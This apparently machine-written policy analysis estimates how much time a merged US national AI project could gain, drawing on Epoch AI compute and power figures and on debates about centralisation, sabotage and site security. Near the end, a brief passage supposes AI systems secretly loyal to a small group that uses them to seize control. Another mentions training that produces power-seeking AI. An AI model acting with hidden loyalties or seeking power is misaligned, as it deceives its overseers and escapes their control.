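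One of the proposals has the same aim as the DX rating. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales didn't use up manufacturing capacity America needed. Radio Free Asia lists this capacity as advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into a finished component. If these are scarce, the rule would give every American AI company priority over Chinese buyers without requiring a national project.

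By then, many people in Washington were arguing about whether AI was moving too fast. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow down, and that OpenAI suspended training of its strongest models. At the end of September, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. A government racing programme would more easily beat companies that had slowed down than the companies of 2024, but part of its apparent speed would come from ignoring a pause that the companies had chosen for safety.

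### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national AI project that the government has started. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in one research platform.

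The mission mainly pools public resources, and its purpose is to use AI to speed up science in areas such as energy and materials rather than to build AGI. It doesn't merge the companies trying to build AGI, although several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to collaborate with it. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects to take part.

Unlike the Commission, the Energy Department has given a figure for speed. It wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which means growth of about 7% a year. Such a doubling would be a lasting rise in the rate of progress, worth far more over time than a one-off gain, but it would be hard to tell whether it had happened.

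The productivity of American research will be difficult to measure because researchers have no agreed unit of scientific output. They could count papers, but AI makes papers easier to write, so a field might publish twice as many without learning twice as much. Patents have a similar problem. A narrower measure would work better, such as the cost of finding a battery material that meets a fixed standard, but separate measures for each field wouldn't add up to a single figure for American research.

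The baseline is another difficulty, because scientists would have adopted commercial AI tools even without the mission. Suppose those tools alone would have raised productivity by 50% in ten years. At that rate, doubling it would have taken about 17 years, so a mission that doubled it in ten would have saved seven. If the commercial tools alone would have doubled productivity in ten years, the mission could hit its target without saving any time. We can't tell from the number of projects which case is closer to the truth. To find out, the Energy Department would need to compare the mission's projects with similar research outside it.

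### Compulsion and public ownership

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, in a dispute that had little to do with the speed of AI development. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth wanted the company to accept any lawful use. He eventually declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain instead of using the Act.

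The threat was about the terms on which the military could use existing models. It wouldn't have given any company more chips or moved researchers between companies. But it could slow a programme like the one the Commission proposed, if that programme depended on the companies' cooperation. A company that expects the government to override its conditions may take longer to sign a contract, and employees who object may leave.

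Proposals in 2026 to give the public a stake in AI companies, or to nationalise them, need the same scrutiny. A stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits, and perhaps a vote. It would speed up research only if the government bought new shares and the company spent the money on something it couldn't otherwise have afforded. When the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it paid with grants it had already awarded the company, so Intel was already due to receive most of the money.

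Nationalisation could go further, because a government that owned several AI companies could order them to combine their chips and share their methods. But if it kept them as separate organisations, their computing power would be as divided as before.

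## Epoch AI's estimate that a US project could gain one to two years

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated for Epoch AI that a national project could get about two years ahead of the existing trend in training compute, and that merging the companies' computers would by itself gain about one year. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the USCC had estimated how much time an American project would save. Berg and Ho wanted to know how large a training run the United States could manage if it tried, and they weren't recommending or predicting a project.

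Berg and Ho imagine a project that the US government starts, that pools the private sector's AI resources, and whose spending reaches about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. They also assume enough money and political support that only physical limits, such as chips and electricity, constrain the project. Under those conditions, they think it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used and about 500 times as much as xAI's Grok 3, the largest model they knew of.

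They check how much compute the project could have in two ways, one based on a budget and the other on chip sales.

### Three years of spending on the scale of Apollo

The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. At the peak of Apollo, NASA received about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho use the larger figure and suppose that the project spends it every year for three years. Their calculation runs like this:

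| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One year's budget | | $244 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with chips giving 30% more performance per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $974 billion at first-year prices |
| Share of the money that buys hardware | 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Computing speed per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Seconds in a 100-day training run | 8.64 million | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
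| Share of peak speed that chips reach in practice | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Gain from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The 0.4 is called utilisation. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so they do far less arithmetic than their specifications allow. The final doubling comes from storing numbers less precisely, which lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second.

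Berg and Ho compare the result with fourfold annual growth in training compute, so each factor of two in the table is worth six months. If the project got the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead of Apollo's, it would lose six months. It would lose another six if 8-bit training didn't work at this scale. The assumption about chip prices has proved slightly pessimistic. Epoch AI now reports that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would raise the total to 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and add about six weeks.

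### Chips that companies would buy anyway

Berg and Ho's other method starts from Nvidia's sales. They estimate that AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and that on existing trends buyers would add about $230 billion worth a year. A project that took over most of this hardware would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. Berg and Ho write that a 100-day run on those chips would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

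That figure looks too high. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. With the same utilisation and 8-bit doubling as in the table, 27 million of them would do about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take 65% utilisation or more than five months. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ still holds, since it lies between Berg and Ho's two results and is close to the corrected one.

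More importantly, the project would spend $244 billion a year, only slightly more than the roughly $230 billion private buyers were already on course to spend. An Apollo-sized project would therefore own little more hardware than the country would have had anyway, and nearly all of its advantage would come from putting that hardware under one organisation. If the government spent $244 billion on top of what companies were spending, the project could have about twice as many chips, but only if manufacturers could make them.

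### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho take their baseline trend from an earlier Epoch AI study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁶. At fourfold growth from that point, companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in four and a half years, around August 2029. The project would reach that scale 20 months earlier, close to the two years that Berg and Ho claim. At the fivefold growth that Epoch AI now reports for frontier language models, companies would reach it around the end of 2028, and the project would gain only a year.

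The estimate for pooling alone comes from a footnote, where Berg and Ho assume that the government can't speed up the energy supply and that the project devotes the same share of its chips to its largest training run as companies do. They think a merger would then multiply the compute available for that run by four or five. For a multiple of 4.5, the conversion formula gives ln 4.5 / ln 4 = 1.08 years, a one-off gain of 13 months.

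Berg and Ho don't say exactly where the rest of the two years comes from, but their footnote suggests an answer. In their main calculation, the project uses all its chips for one 100-day training run, which takes 27% of its computing power for the year. Companies devote a much smaller share to their final runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Their figures for two Chinese companies are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Going from OpenAI's share to 27% would make the largest run about 2.8 times bigger, a gain of nine months. Adding the 13 months from pooling gives 22 months.

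If this reconstruction is right, almost half of the gain doesn't require a merger. OpenAI could make its next training run much larger by stopping its experiments and its service to customers for 100 days. It has good reasons not to, and at least one would also apply to a national project, which would need experiments to find out what to train.

### Electricity for 27 million chips

Berg and Ho estimate that the project's chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They conclude that power would limit the project less than chips would. But the chips would probably need about two and a half times as much power as they estimate.

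According to Berg and Ho's notes, a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip, and cooling and other overheads add 10%. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 38 GW. The project would have newer chips, and Berg and Ho assume that efficiency improves by 40% a year, which makes a chip 2.7 times as efficient after three years. Even if all 27 million chips were that efficient, they would need 14 GW. Berg and Ho's estimate is 7.4 GW, so they must have reduced the figure further, and the only input left in their notes is the utilisation of 0.4. Without that reduction, their estimate becomes about 18.5 GW.

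Low utilisation reduces the arithmetic a chip does by more than it reduces the electricity the chip uses. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws much of its full power while it moves data and waits for other chips. In its earlier study, Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts for each H100 in the cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 model and made no deduction for utilisation.

More recent figures also suggest a larger power requirement. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of data centre capacity for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, 27 million would need 30 GW, or 15 GW if every chip were twice as efficient as OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a lower ratio of more than 10 GW for 15 million, so the project would need at least 18 GW before allowing for newer chips.

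The correction makes Berg and Ho's plans for supplying the power much harder to carry out. They note that the United States had 8.8 GW of newly planned gas-fired capacity due in 2027, which would cover the original 7.4 GW but less than half of the corrected 18.5 GW. They also consider expanding planned data centre sites at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania with electricity from nearby power plants. By their figures, this would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, but at 18.5 GW it would take about 10% or 29%.

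A single site on that scale seems infeasible by the end of 2027. If the project had just 7.4 GW, it could run about 11 million of its 27 million chips, and its training run would shrink by 60%. It would then lose eight of the months it had gained.

Spreading the work over many sites would avoid most of this problem. Companies need electricity for their chips whether or not the government pools them, so many of the chips would already have power at their existing sites. Berg and Ho examined a single site because they considered it the hardest case. The earlier Epoch AI study estimated that a training run distributed across the United States could draw between 2 and 45 GW by 2030, and that connections between data centres would probably be fast enough. The project would still have to coordinate a very large number of sites. The largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million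 H100s. Meta expects one with 3.7 million by January 2028, and the project would need seven of that size.

### Companies now outspend the imagined project

Private spending has grown so quickly that Berg and Ho's budget no longer looks large. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, more than the $732 billion that the project would spend in three years. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion, nearly a year of the project's budget. Some of the companies' money will go to warehouses, rockets and other things besides AI. But Epoch AI estimates that AI investment worldwide is approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of American GDP. At the peak of Apollo, NASA's spending was 0.8% of GDP.

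The chip figures went out of date just as quickly. Manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled that year. If it kept growing at that rate, it passed 27 million in the spring of 2026. A project that merged all American AI chips at the end of 2027 would therefore have far more computing power than Berg and Ho expected, but so would the companies it had to outpace.

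OpenAI alone might come close to the size of Epoch AI's hypothetical national project. Two more years of its recent fourfold growth would give it the equivalent of 28 million H100s at the end of 2027. OpenAI itself forecasts data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If that means 12 GW, it would have roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, allowing for more efficient chips. It would need many of them to serve its users, which took about half of its compute in 2025.

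If the government had given OpenAI one year of the Apollo-sized budget in 2026, the $244 billion would have bought about 6.5 million H100-equivalents, based on Berg and Ho's chip price adjusted for the faster improvement since. OpenAI was on course to have 7 million at the end of the year, so the money would have nearly doubled its computing power and gained it about six months. Because the companies' own spending is growing so fast, the same budget would gain OpenAI much less time in 2027. It would buy almost 10 million H100-equivalents, but OpenAI would by then have 28 million if its growth continued, so it would gain only two and a half months.

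Those purchases could also drive up prices, as Berg and Ho acknowledge. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first part of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. If the project pushed chip prices up by the same amount, its budget would buy 23% fewer chips, and it would lose about two months.

### If private growth slows

Public money would matter more if the companies ran short of cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five companies spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Investors' fears about AI spending helped cut the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index by more than $1 trillion in one day. If the leading developer's compute grew only twofold a year instead of fourfold, the same 4.5-fold multiple from pooling would equal more than two years of growth.

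Growth could also slow because the projects are getting larger. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new factory for advanced chips takes four or five. Epoch suggested that these delays could postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The delays haven't slowed OpenAI much yet, since it planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

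Epoch AI mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten these waits. The government could pay for factories and power plants before anyone knew whether the next model would make money, while private investors prefer to see the results of one expansion before paying for another. But a project that began in July 2025 would have had to take chips from other buyers through the end of 2027, because a new factory couldn't have supplied any by then.

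Berg and Ho's most serious caveat about supply is that a national project might begin because of a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. In their budget calculation, the project buys 42% of its computing power in the third year because chips have improved by then. If a war cut off that year's deliveries, the project's training run would be 42% smaller, a loss of about five months on the old trend. But companies outside the project would also stop getting chips. Merging existing stocks would then be almost the only way to make a training run larger, so pooling could save more time even though AGI would probably come later.

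### How many chips a merger could bring together

Berg and Ho's multiple of four to five depends on how unevenly companies share the country's chips. Epoch AI has since estimated that the five leading AI laboratories together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI, the largest user. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are very uncertain. At fourfold annual growth, merging all five would gain 11 months, slightly less than Berg and Ho's figure.

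The government could collect more compute by taking chips from their owners instead of merging the laboratories that use them. The five laboratories probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, those five owners had about 11 million, more than six times as many as OpenAI used. Putting all of them into one project would gain about 16 months, but it would take computing power away from cloud customers and Instagram's recommendation systems. Some of the chips are also outside the United States.

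A pooled project's possible compute advantage over a leading company will shrink if the leading companies keep growing faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and hold about 80% within five years. If each had 40%, a project that took over every AI chip in the world would have only two and a half times as much compute as either company. The project would gain eight months if the companies' compute were still growing fourfold a year. By then, though, the two companies could hardly grow much faster than the world's chip supply. If their growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, the project would gain a full year.

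### More compute and better AI

Berg and Ho say in their subtitle that a project could speed up "compute scaling" by two years. They go further in their discussion, saying it could greatly accelerate AI progress, but they calculate only how much compute the project would have.

Extra compute saves less time if methods are also improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates that methods improve about three- or fourfold a year. Even if they improved only 2.5-fold, fourfold growth in training compute would make effective compute grow tenfold a year. At that rate, the 4.5-fold increase from pooling would save ln 4.5 / ln 10 years, or about eight months instead of 13. The gain from the whole package would fall from two years to about 14 months.

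Eight months may be too low if some of those methods help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

Other improvements come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny compared with frontier runs, so the balance could be different at that scale. If it's similar, a merger that combined the companies' datasets and data-cleaning techniques might bring gains that merging their chips would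 not.

The project would also need enough computing power for experiments. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI systems have already roughly doubled the speed of AI research by doing more of the work, and that a shortage of computing power has not prevented this. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later. If it did, a pooled project might reach AGI sooner by using its extra chips for experiments than by putting them all into one giant training run, even though its largest model would then be much smaller than Berg and Ho's.

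Some experiments have to be run in sequence. Berg and Ho warn that companies need trial runs before a large increase in scale, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered GPT generation. The project would attempt a 500-fold increase over Grok 3. If it made three intermediate jumps, and each took four months to train and two to study, they would take 18 of the 30 months between July 2025 and the end of 2027. More chips would do little to shorten the time people need to understand what went wrong.

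### What OpenAI gained from its own growth in compute

OpenAI's recent history shows how far compute and capability can diverge. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code.

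OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, but its base models barely improved on this measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out how little GPT-4 differed from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The finished models improved enormously because OpenAI trained them to reason step by step and found better ways to train them after pretraining. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI still needed the chips for experiments, later training and serving users, but converting their growth into years of pretraining progress would have greatly overestimated that progress.

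In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, had been falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's growth in computing power does not by itself explain a change that large.

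In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a plausible explanation, arguing that the jump was mostly a one-off catch-up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once, when it also had much more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used.

The loss record also has weaknesses. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the record leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of how the company measured it, since the sample was small.

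If gw is right, the value of extra chips depends heavily on when they arrive. A 2024 merger that gave OpenAI 4.5 times as much compute might have done little for its pretraining, because OpenAI wasn't making full use of the compute it had. The merger could have helped a great deal if one of the other companies already knew how to fix that problem and had to share the solution. By early 2026, with the problem solved and two years of better methods available, the same chips could have produced a much stronger model within months.

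## Hadshar and Davidson on why a single project might not be faster

Berg and Ho worked out how many chips a merged project could have, but didn't ask whether its managers would use them as well as the companies do. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had raised that question in December 2024, in a note for Forethought, an organisation that studies how society could handle the arrival of very advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and don't estimate any of the effects in months, but they list more ways a merger could lose time than Aschenbrenner, the USCC or Epoch AI do.

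By "centralising", Hadshar and Davidson mean either merging all the existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. In a LessWrong discussion of the Forethought note, Davidson offered the simpler test of whether only one project does pretraining. By that test, development isn't centralised if several companies train their own models under strict licences, however closely the government watches them. The note mostly uses "Western" to mean American, because they assume AGI will come too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it.

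### What merged computers would add

Hadshar and Davidson start from the expectation that putting all Western compute into one project would speed up AGI development. That is a sensible starting point, because two clusters of a million chips combine into two million chips. Discoveries don't always add up this way, since two teams may have made the same one.

But merging the AGI projects wouldn't bring all Western compute together. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Shutting down every project except the leader would give the leader no more chips unless it could take over its competitors' chips.

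### Whether one project would be well run

Hadshar and Davidson don't say how much the extra bureaucracy would slow a single project. Two days after the Forethought note came out, Xavier_ORourke made the point more forcefully in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Xavier_ORourke argued that an AI project's speed depends on thousands of small management decisions, such as whom to hire and promote, which research to favour, how to debug a training run and how to pass knowledge between teams. Small differences compound, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might make much less progress than a well-run one.

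If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. A management gap that large would more than cancel the 13 months a project would gain from Berg and Ho's 4.5-fold compute multiple.

The commenter also argued that when several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace, and that a single project would probably be managed less well than that company. Suppose five companies differ in how much progress they get from each chip, with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The best of the five will score about 1.33 on average, while a new organisation drawn from the same range will average 1. The merged project would then get 25% less from its chips than the best company, a loss of two and a half months. On these numbers, this selection effect alone wouldn't make a merger slower. For it to be slower, the merged project would have to be much worse than an average company,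 or have much less extra compute than Berg and Ho expect.

Xavier_ORourke gave three reasons why the Manhattan Project is a poor guide: companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on AGI, capital markets can now finance much larger projects, and nobody yet knows exactly how the first AGI will work. The commenter's gut feeling was that fully consolidating AI development would more likely slow it down than speed it up.

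Hadshar replied the same day, saying that the note already mentioned bureaucracy and reduced innovation. She tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow things down, but said she hadn't thought deeply about how much more compute a central project would have. She could imagine changing her mind if it were "lots more".

Berg and Ho's later estimate quantifies her condition. With 4.5 times the leading company's compute, a merged project needs to get only 22% as much from each chip to come out ahead, before allowing for any time lost in merging. If the leading companies grow until pooling offers only 2.5 times as much compute, the threshold rises to 40%.

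Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing over 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data centre builders, for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the company Gladstone AI. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they asked, some of them in government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit officials to high-level supervision and to overseeing security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the AI companies did the research. They also want Congress to provide funding that doesn't expire with the fiscal year, so that budget disputes can't stop the work. These arrangements could reduce the bureaucracy that Hadshar and Davidson worry about, though company managers might then spend a lot of time answering to officials.

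### Fewer independent lines of research

Hadshar and Davidson also think fewer projects could reduce innovation. At present, a researcher whose manager rejects an idea can take it to another company, or start one. In a merged project, the same leadership would decide on every large experiment.

Suppose one unfashionable method is the quickest way to AGI, and each company's leadership has a 40% chance of backing it. If five companies decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, compared with 40% under a single leadership. Real companies copy one another and hire one another's staff, so their decisions aren't independent and the true gap is smaller.

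A single project could keep some of this variety. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers how to tell when a crash programme could produce AGI, argues that parallel approaches make progress more robust, because the failure of one doesn't stop the others. It suggests creating several research units within a programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether a national project would be one "mega-project" or contain several distinct projects. The teams would need budgets that central leadership couldn't easily cut, which would leave less compute for the single enormous training run that Berg and Ho imagine.

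Hadshar and Davidson also suggest merging only part of the work. A central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, then give several private companies access to models close to its best to fine-tune and sell. They propose this to limit the project's power, but it could also make development faster. The largest training run would get the pooled chips, while companies would still compete over later training, which has recently produced many of the improvements in finished models.

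Variety matters for safety research too, Davidson argued in the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought note. One commenter had compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are safe AI systems and others are dangerous ones. A single dangerous system could be catastrophic, so the commenter wanted as few draws as possible. Davidson replied that one responsible company could also help everyone, by finding a method for making AI safe or showing convincingly that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two in five chance of solving it.

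The commenter doubted that a company would give such a valuable method to its competitors. If the company kept it secret, the other three projects would still be dangerous. But evidence of danger is easier to share than a trade secret, and Davidson thought that closing four of the top five companies at random would make such evidence less likely to appear. A merger might therefore delay safety research even if it made AI more capable sooner.

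### How China might respond

Hadshar and Davidson warn that China might merge its own projects in response. The time it gained would depend partly on how thinly it had spread its chips among them. Suppose ten Chinese companies had equal amounts of compute, and compute grew fourfold a year in both countries. Merging them would give the Chinese project ten times the compute of any one company, a gain of 20 months. If the American merger gained 13 months, both countries would reach AGI sooner, but the American lead would shrink by seven months.

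The even split among ten companies is hypothetical, and a merged Chinese project could still have much less compute than an American one. Hadshar and Davidson accept that China might not have enough compute to compete, in which case an American merger could increase the US lead.

Harris and Harris give conflicting answers on how much faster China could go. They say China would notice an American project from the start, because nobody could hide its energy use, and would accelerate its own work in response. But they also doubt that China could push much harder than it already does. They cite the 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure that China announced in early 2025, within days of OpenAI's announcement of its Stargate data centre project. If China were already going as fast as it could, an American merger would not speed it up. However, there is only weak evidence that China was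 racing towards AGI in 2024, which suggests that it had some room to accelerate.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest that China might try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Harris and Harris describe a quieter method. Chinese factories make many of the generators, transformers and other parts that American data centres need, so China could keep more of them for itself and deliver American orders late, and buyers might blame the delays on high demand.

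A single act of sabotage could delay a project by months. Harris and Harris visited a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom thought someone could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The centre's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The attack would put a $2 billion facility out of action, but protecting against it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

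Harris and Harris think sabotage is just as likely if private companies keep developing AI on their own as if they merge, but a merger could make each attack more damaging. Suppose an attack shuts the leading company's main data centre for six months, and the second-placed company is two months behind. The country loses two months, because the second company carries on. If all the work had moved to the damaged site, the country would lose six.

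"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats sabotage as the normal response to a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument in response to critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025). They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage others could never overcome, and that it would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to its survival.

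If that is right, a state project could be delayed even without an attack, because a government that believed the threat might slow down to avoid provoking one. The delays could also continue indefinitely, since a rival willing to attack once could do so again whenever the project came close. The argument also applies to a private company that gets near superintelligence, so the extra delay from merging depends on whether it would bring the threat forward. It probably would if the government announced that it aimed to win a race. However, Harris and Harris note, crediting Hendrycks, that an attack on a data centre need not destroy the AI model, because a developer can keep the weights safe elsewhere and lose only the ability to run or improve the model for a while.

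### Speeding up early in order to slow down later

Like Aschenbrenner, Hadshar and Davidson think a larger lead could let the United States slow down later. They would put the pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work would be especially valuable.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and merging adds seven months to its lead. It could then pause for six months and still be seven months ahead, one month more than before merging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expresses a similar hope that centralisation might provide more "breathing room".

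Hadshar and Davidson's argument assumes that governments act rationally and judge the size of the lead correctly. If American officials thought China was two months behind when it was really 13, they might refuse to use that lead to pause. Harris and Harris want better intelligence on Chinese AI partly so that the United States can choose not to build superintelligence if it seems too hard to control.

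Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a project created to beat China would use its time this way. Its leaders would have won their funding and authority by warning that China might get there first, so stopping at the crucial moment would be politically hard. Whether a merged project would order a pause therefore depends heavily on why the government created it. If Congress had written conditions for a pause into the law from the beginning, the leaders could more easily defend one.

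### Unclear on speed, probably bad overall

Hadshar and Davidson find it unclear whether the gain from merging compute would outweigh the losses. Their best guess is that centralising wouldn't significantly increase the chance that the United States develops AGI before China, because China would speed up and try harder to steal American models. They would be more optimistic if the merger turned out to be surprisingly efficient.

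Hadshar and Davidson oppose centralisation for a different reason. They think it would probably be bad overall because it would give one project too much power. No Western competitor would have the expertise to expose the project's wrongdoing or the incentive to offer the public better AI. The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be. They worry that a small group could use it to seize permanent control, perhaps with AI systems secretly loyal to that group.

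That objection would stand even if merging saved two years, so their opposition isn't evidence that a merger would be slow. In a footnote, they consider a case where slowness would help, though they give it little weight. If competing companies would have put the United States far enough ahead to dominate the world, a merger that slowed it down enough for China to keep up would leave power less concentrated.

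Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure of their overall judgement and warn readers against being very confident that centralising would be good. They think how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### How long it would take to secure the sites

The Forethought note doesn't estimate how long a merger would take. Harris and Harris don't either, but they give times for some of the work that a secure project would need:

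| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Protect existing systems against most operations by leading state hackers | At least 18 months to two years |
| Build a new data centre | Well over a year |
| Build a large gas power plant | Five to seven years, or just over two if the government removed permit and supply problems |
| Move production of key components to the United States or its allies | Years |

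The 18-month figure comes from one AI security expert and assumes a "massive investment". Even then, the companies would reach only Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from a 2024 study. The same expert thought that Level 5, which covers top-priority attacks by the most capable states, would almost certainly need completely new data centres. Several teams have looked into upgrading existing data centres to the security that Harris and Harris want, and have preliminarily concluded that it can't be done.

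Not all of this time would be lost. Companies could keep doing research at their current sites while builders prepared a secure one, so a two-year construction job might interrupt the work for only a few weeks. But Harris and Harris want the project to be secure before it makes progress towards superintelligence, because they think China would otherwise steal the results. If the government enforced that strictly and stopped the work for 18 months, merging would save only 13 of them, and AGI would arrive five months later than without the project, though China might also be less able to steal it.

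The new site might also have too little power. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that connections between data centres in different states would be too vulnerable to attack, which favours putting the project in one region. They think gas turbines could quickly supply 3 to 5 GW there, perhaps more. The project Berg and Ho imagine would need about 18.5 GW on the corrected calculation. If 5 GW were the limit, the secure site could run about 27% of the project's chips. The compute multiple would then fall from 4.5 to about 1.2, a gain of less than two months.

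So the project might have to choose between the strictest security and most of its extra compute. Elsewhere, Harris and Harris allow for a cluster spread over several sites, with constant monitoring of the fibre links between them. The project's speed could depend more on whether that is secure enough than on another year of public funding.

Vetting would take time too. A senior researcher at a leading American company told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad. Harris and Harris consider the ordinary process for Top Secret clearances too slow, and want private firms to do faster checks. Some researchers would fail the checks, and others might refuse to move from San Francisco to a remote site where security staff monitored their phones. Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would accept these conditions rather than miss the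 chance to work on superintelligence. If they are wrong, the project would lose people who understand the companies' methods, and replacements would need time to learn those methods.

### How much of the gain would be left

The conversion formula can include two of these losses. Let *m* be the compute multiple from pooling, *g* the yearly growth factor, *e* the merged project's efficiency with each chip compared with the leading company's, and *d* the number of months for which merging stops the work. Then:

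net months gained = 12 × ln(*m* × *e*) / ln *g* − *d*

With a multiple of 4.5 and fourfold yearly growth, perfect efficiency and no standstill give a gain of 13 months. If the project uses its chips only half as well, its compute is worth 2.25 times the leader's and the gain falls to seven months. A six-month standstill then reduces it to one month. Other combinations give these results, in months:

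| Efficiency per chip | No standstill | Six-month standstill | Twelve-month standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| 75% | 10.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | 7 | 1 | −5 |
| 25% | 1 | −5 | −11 |

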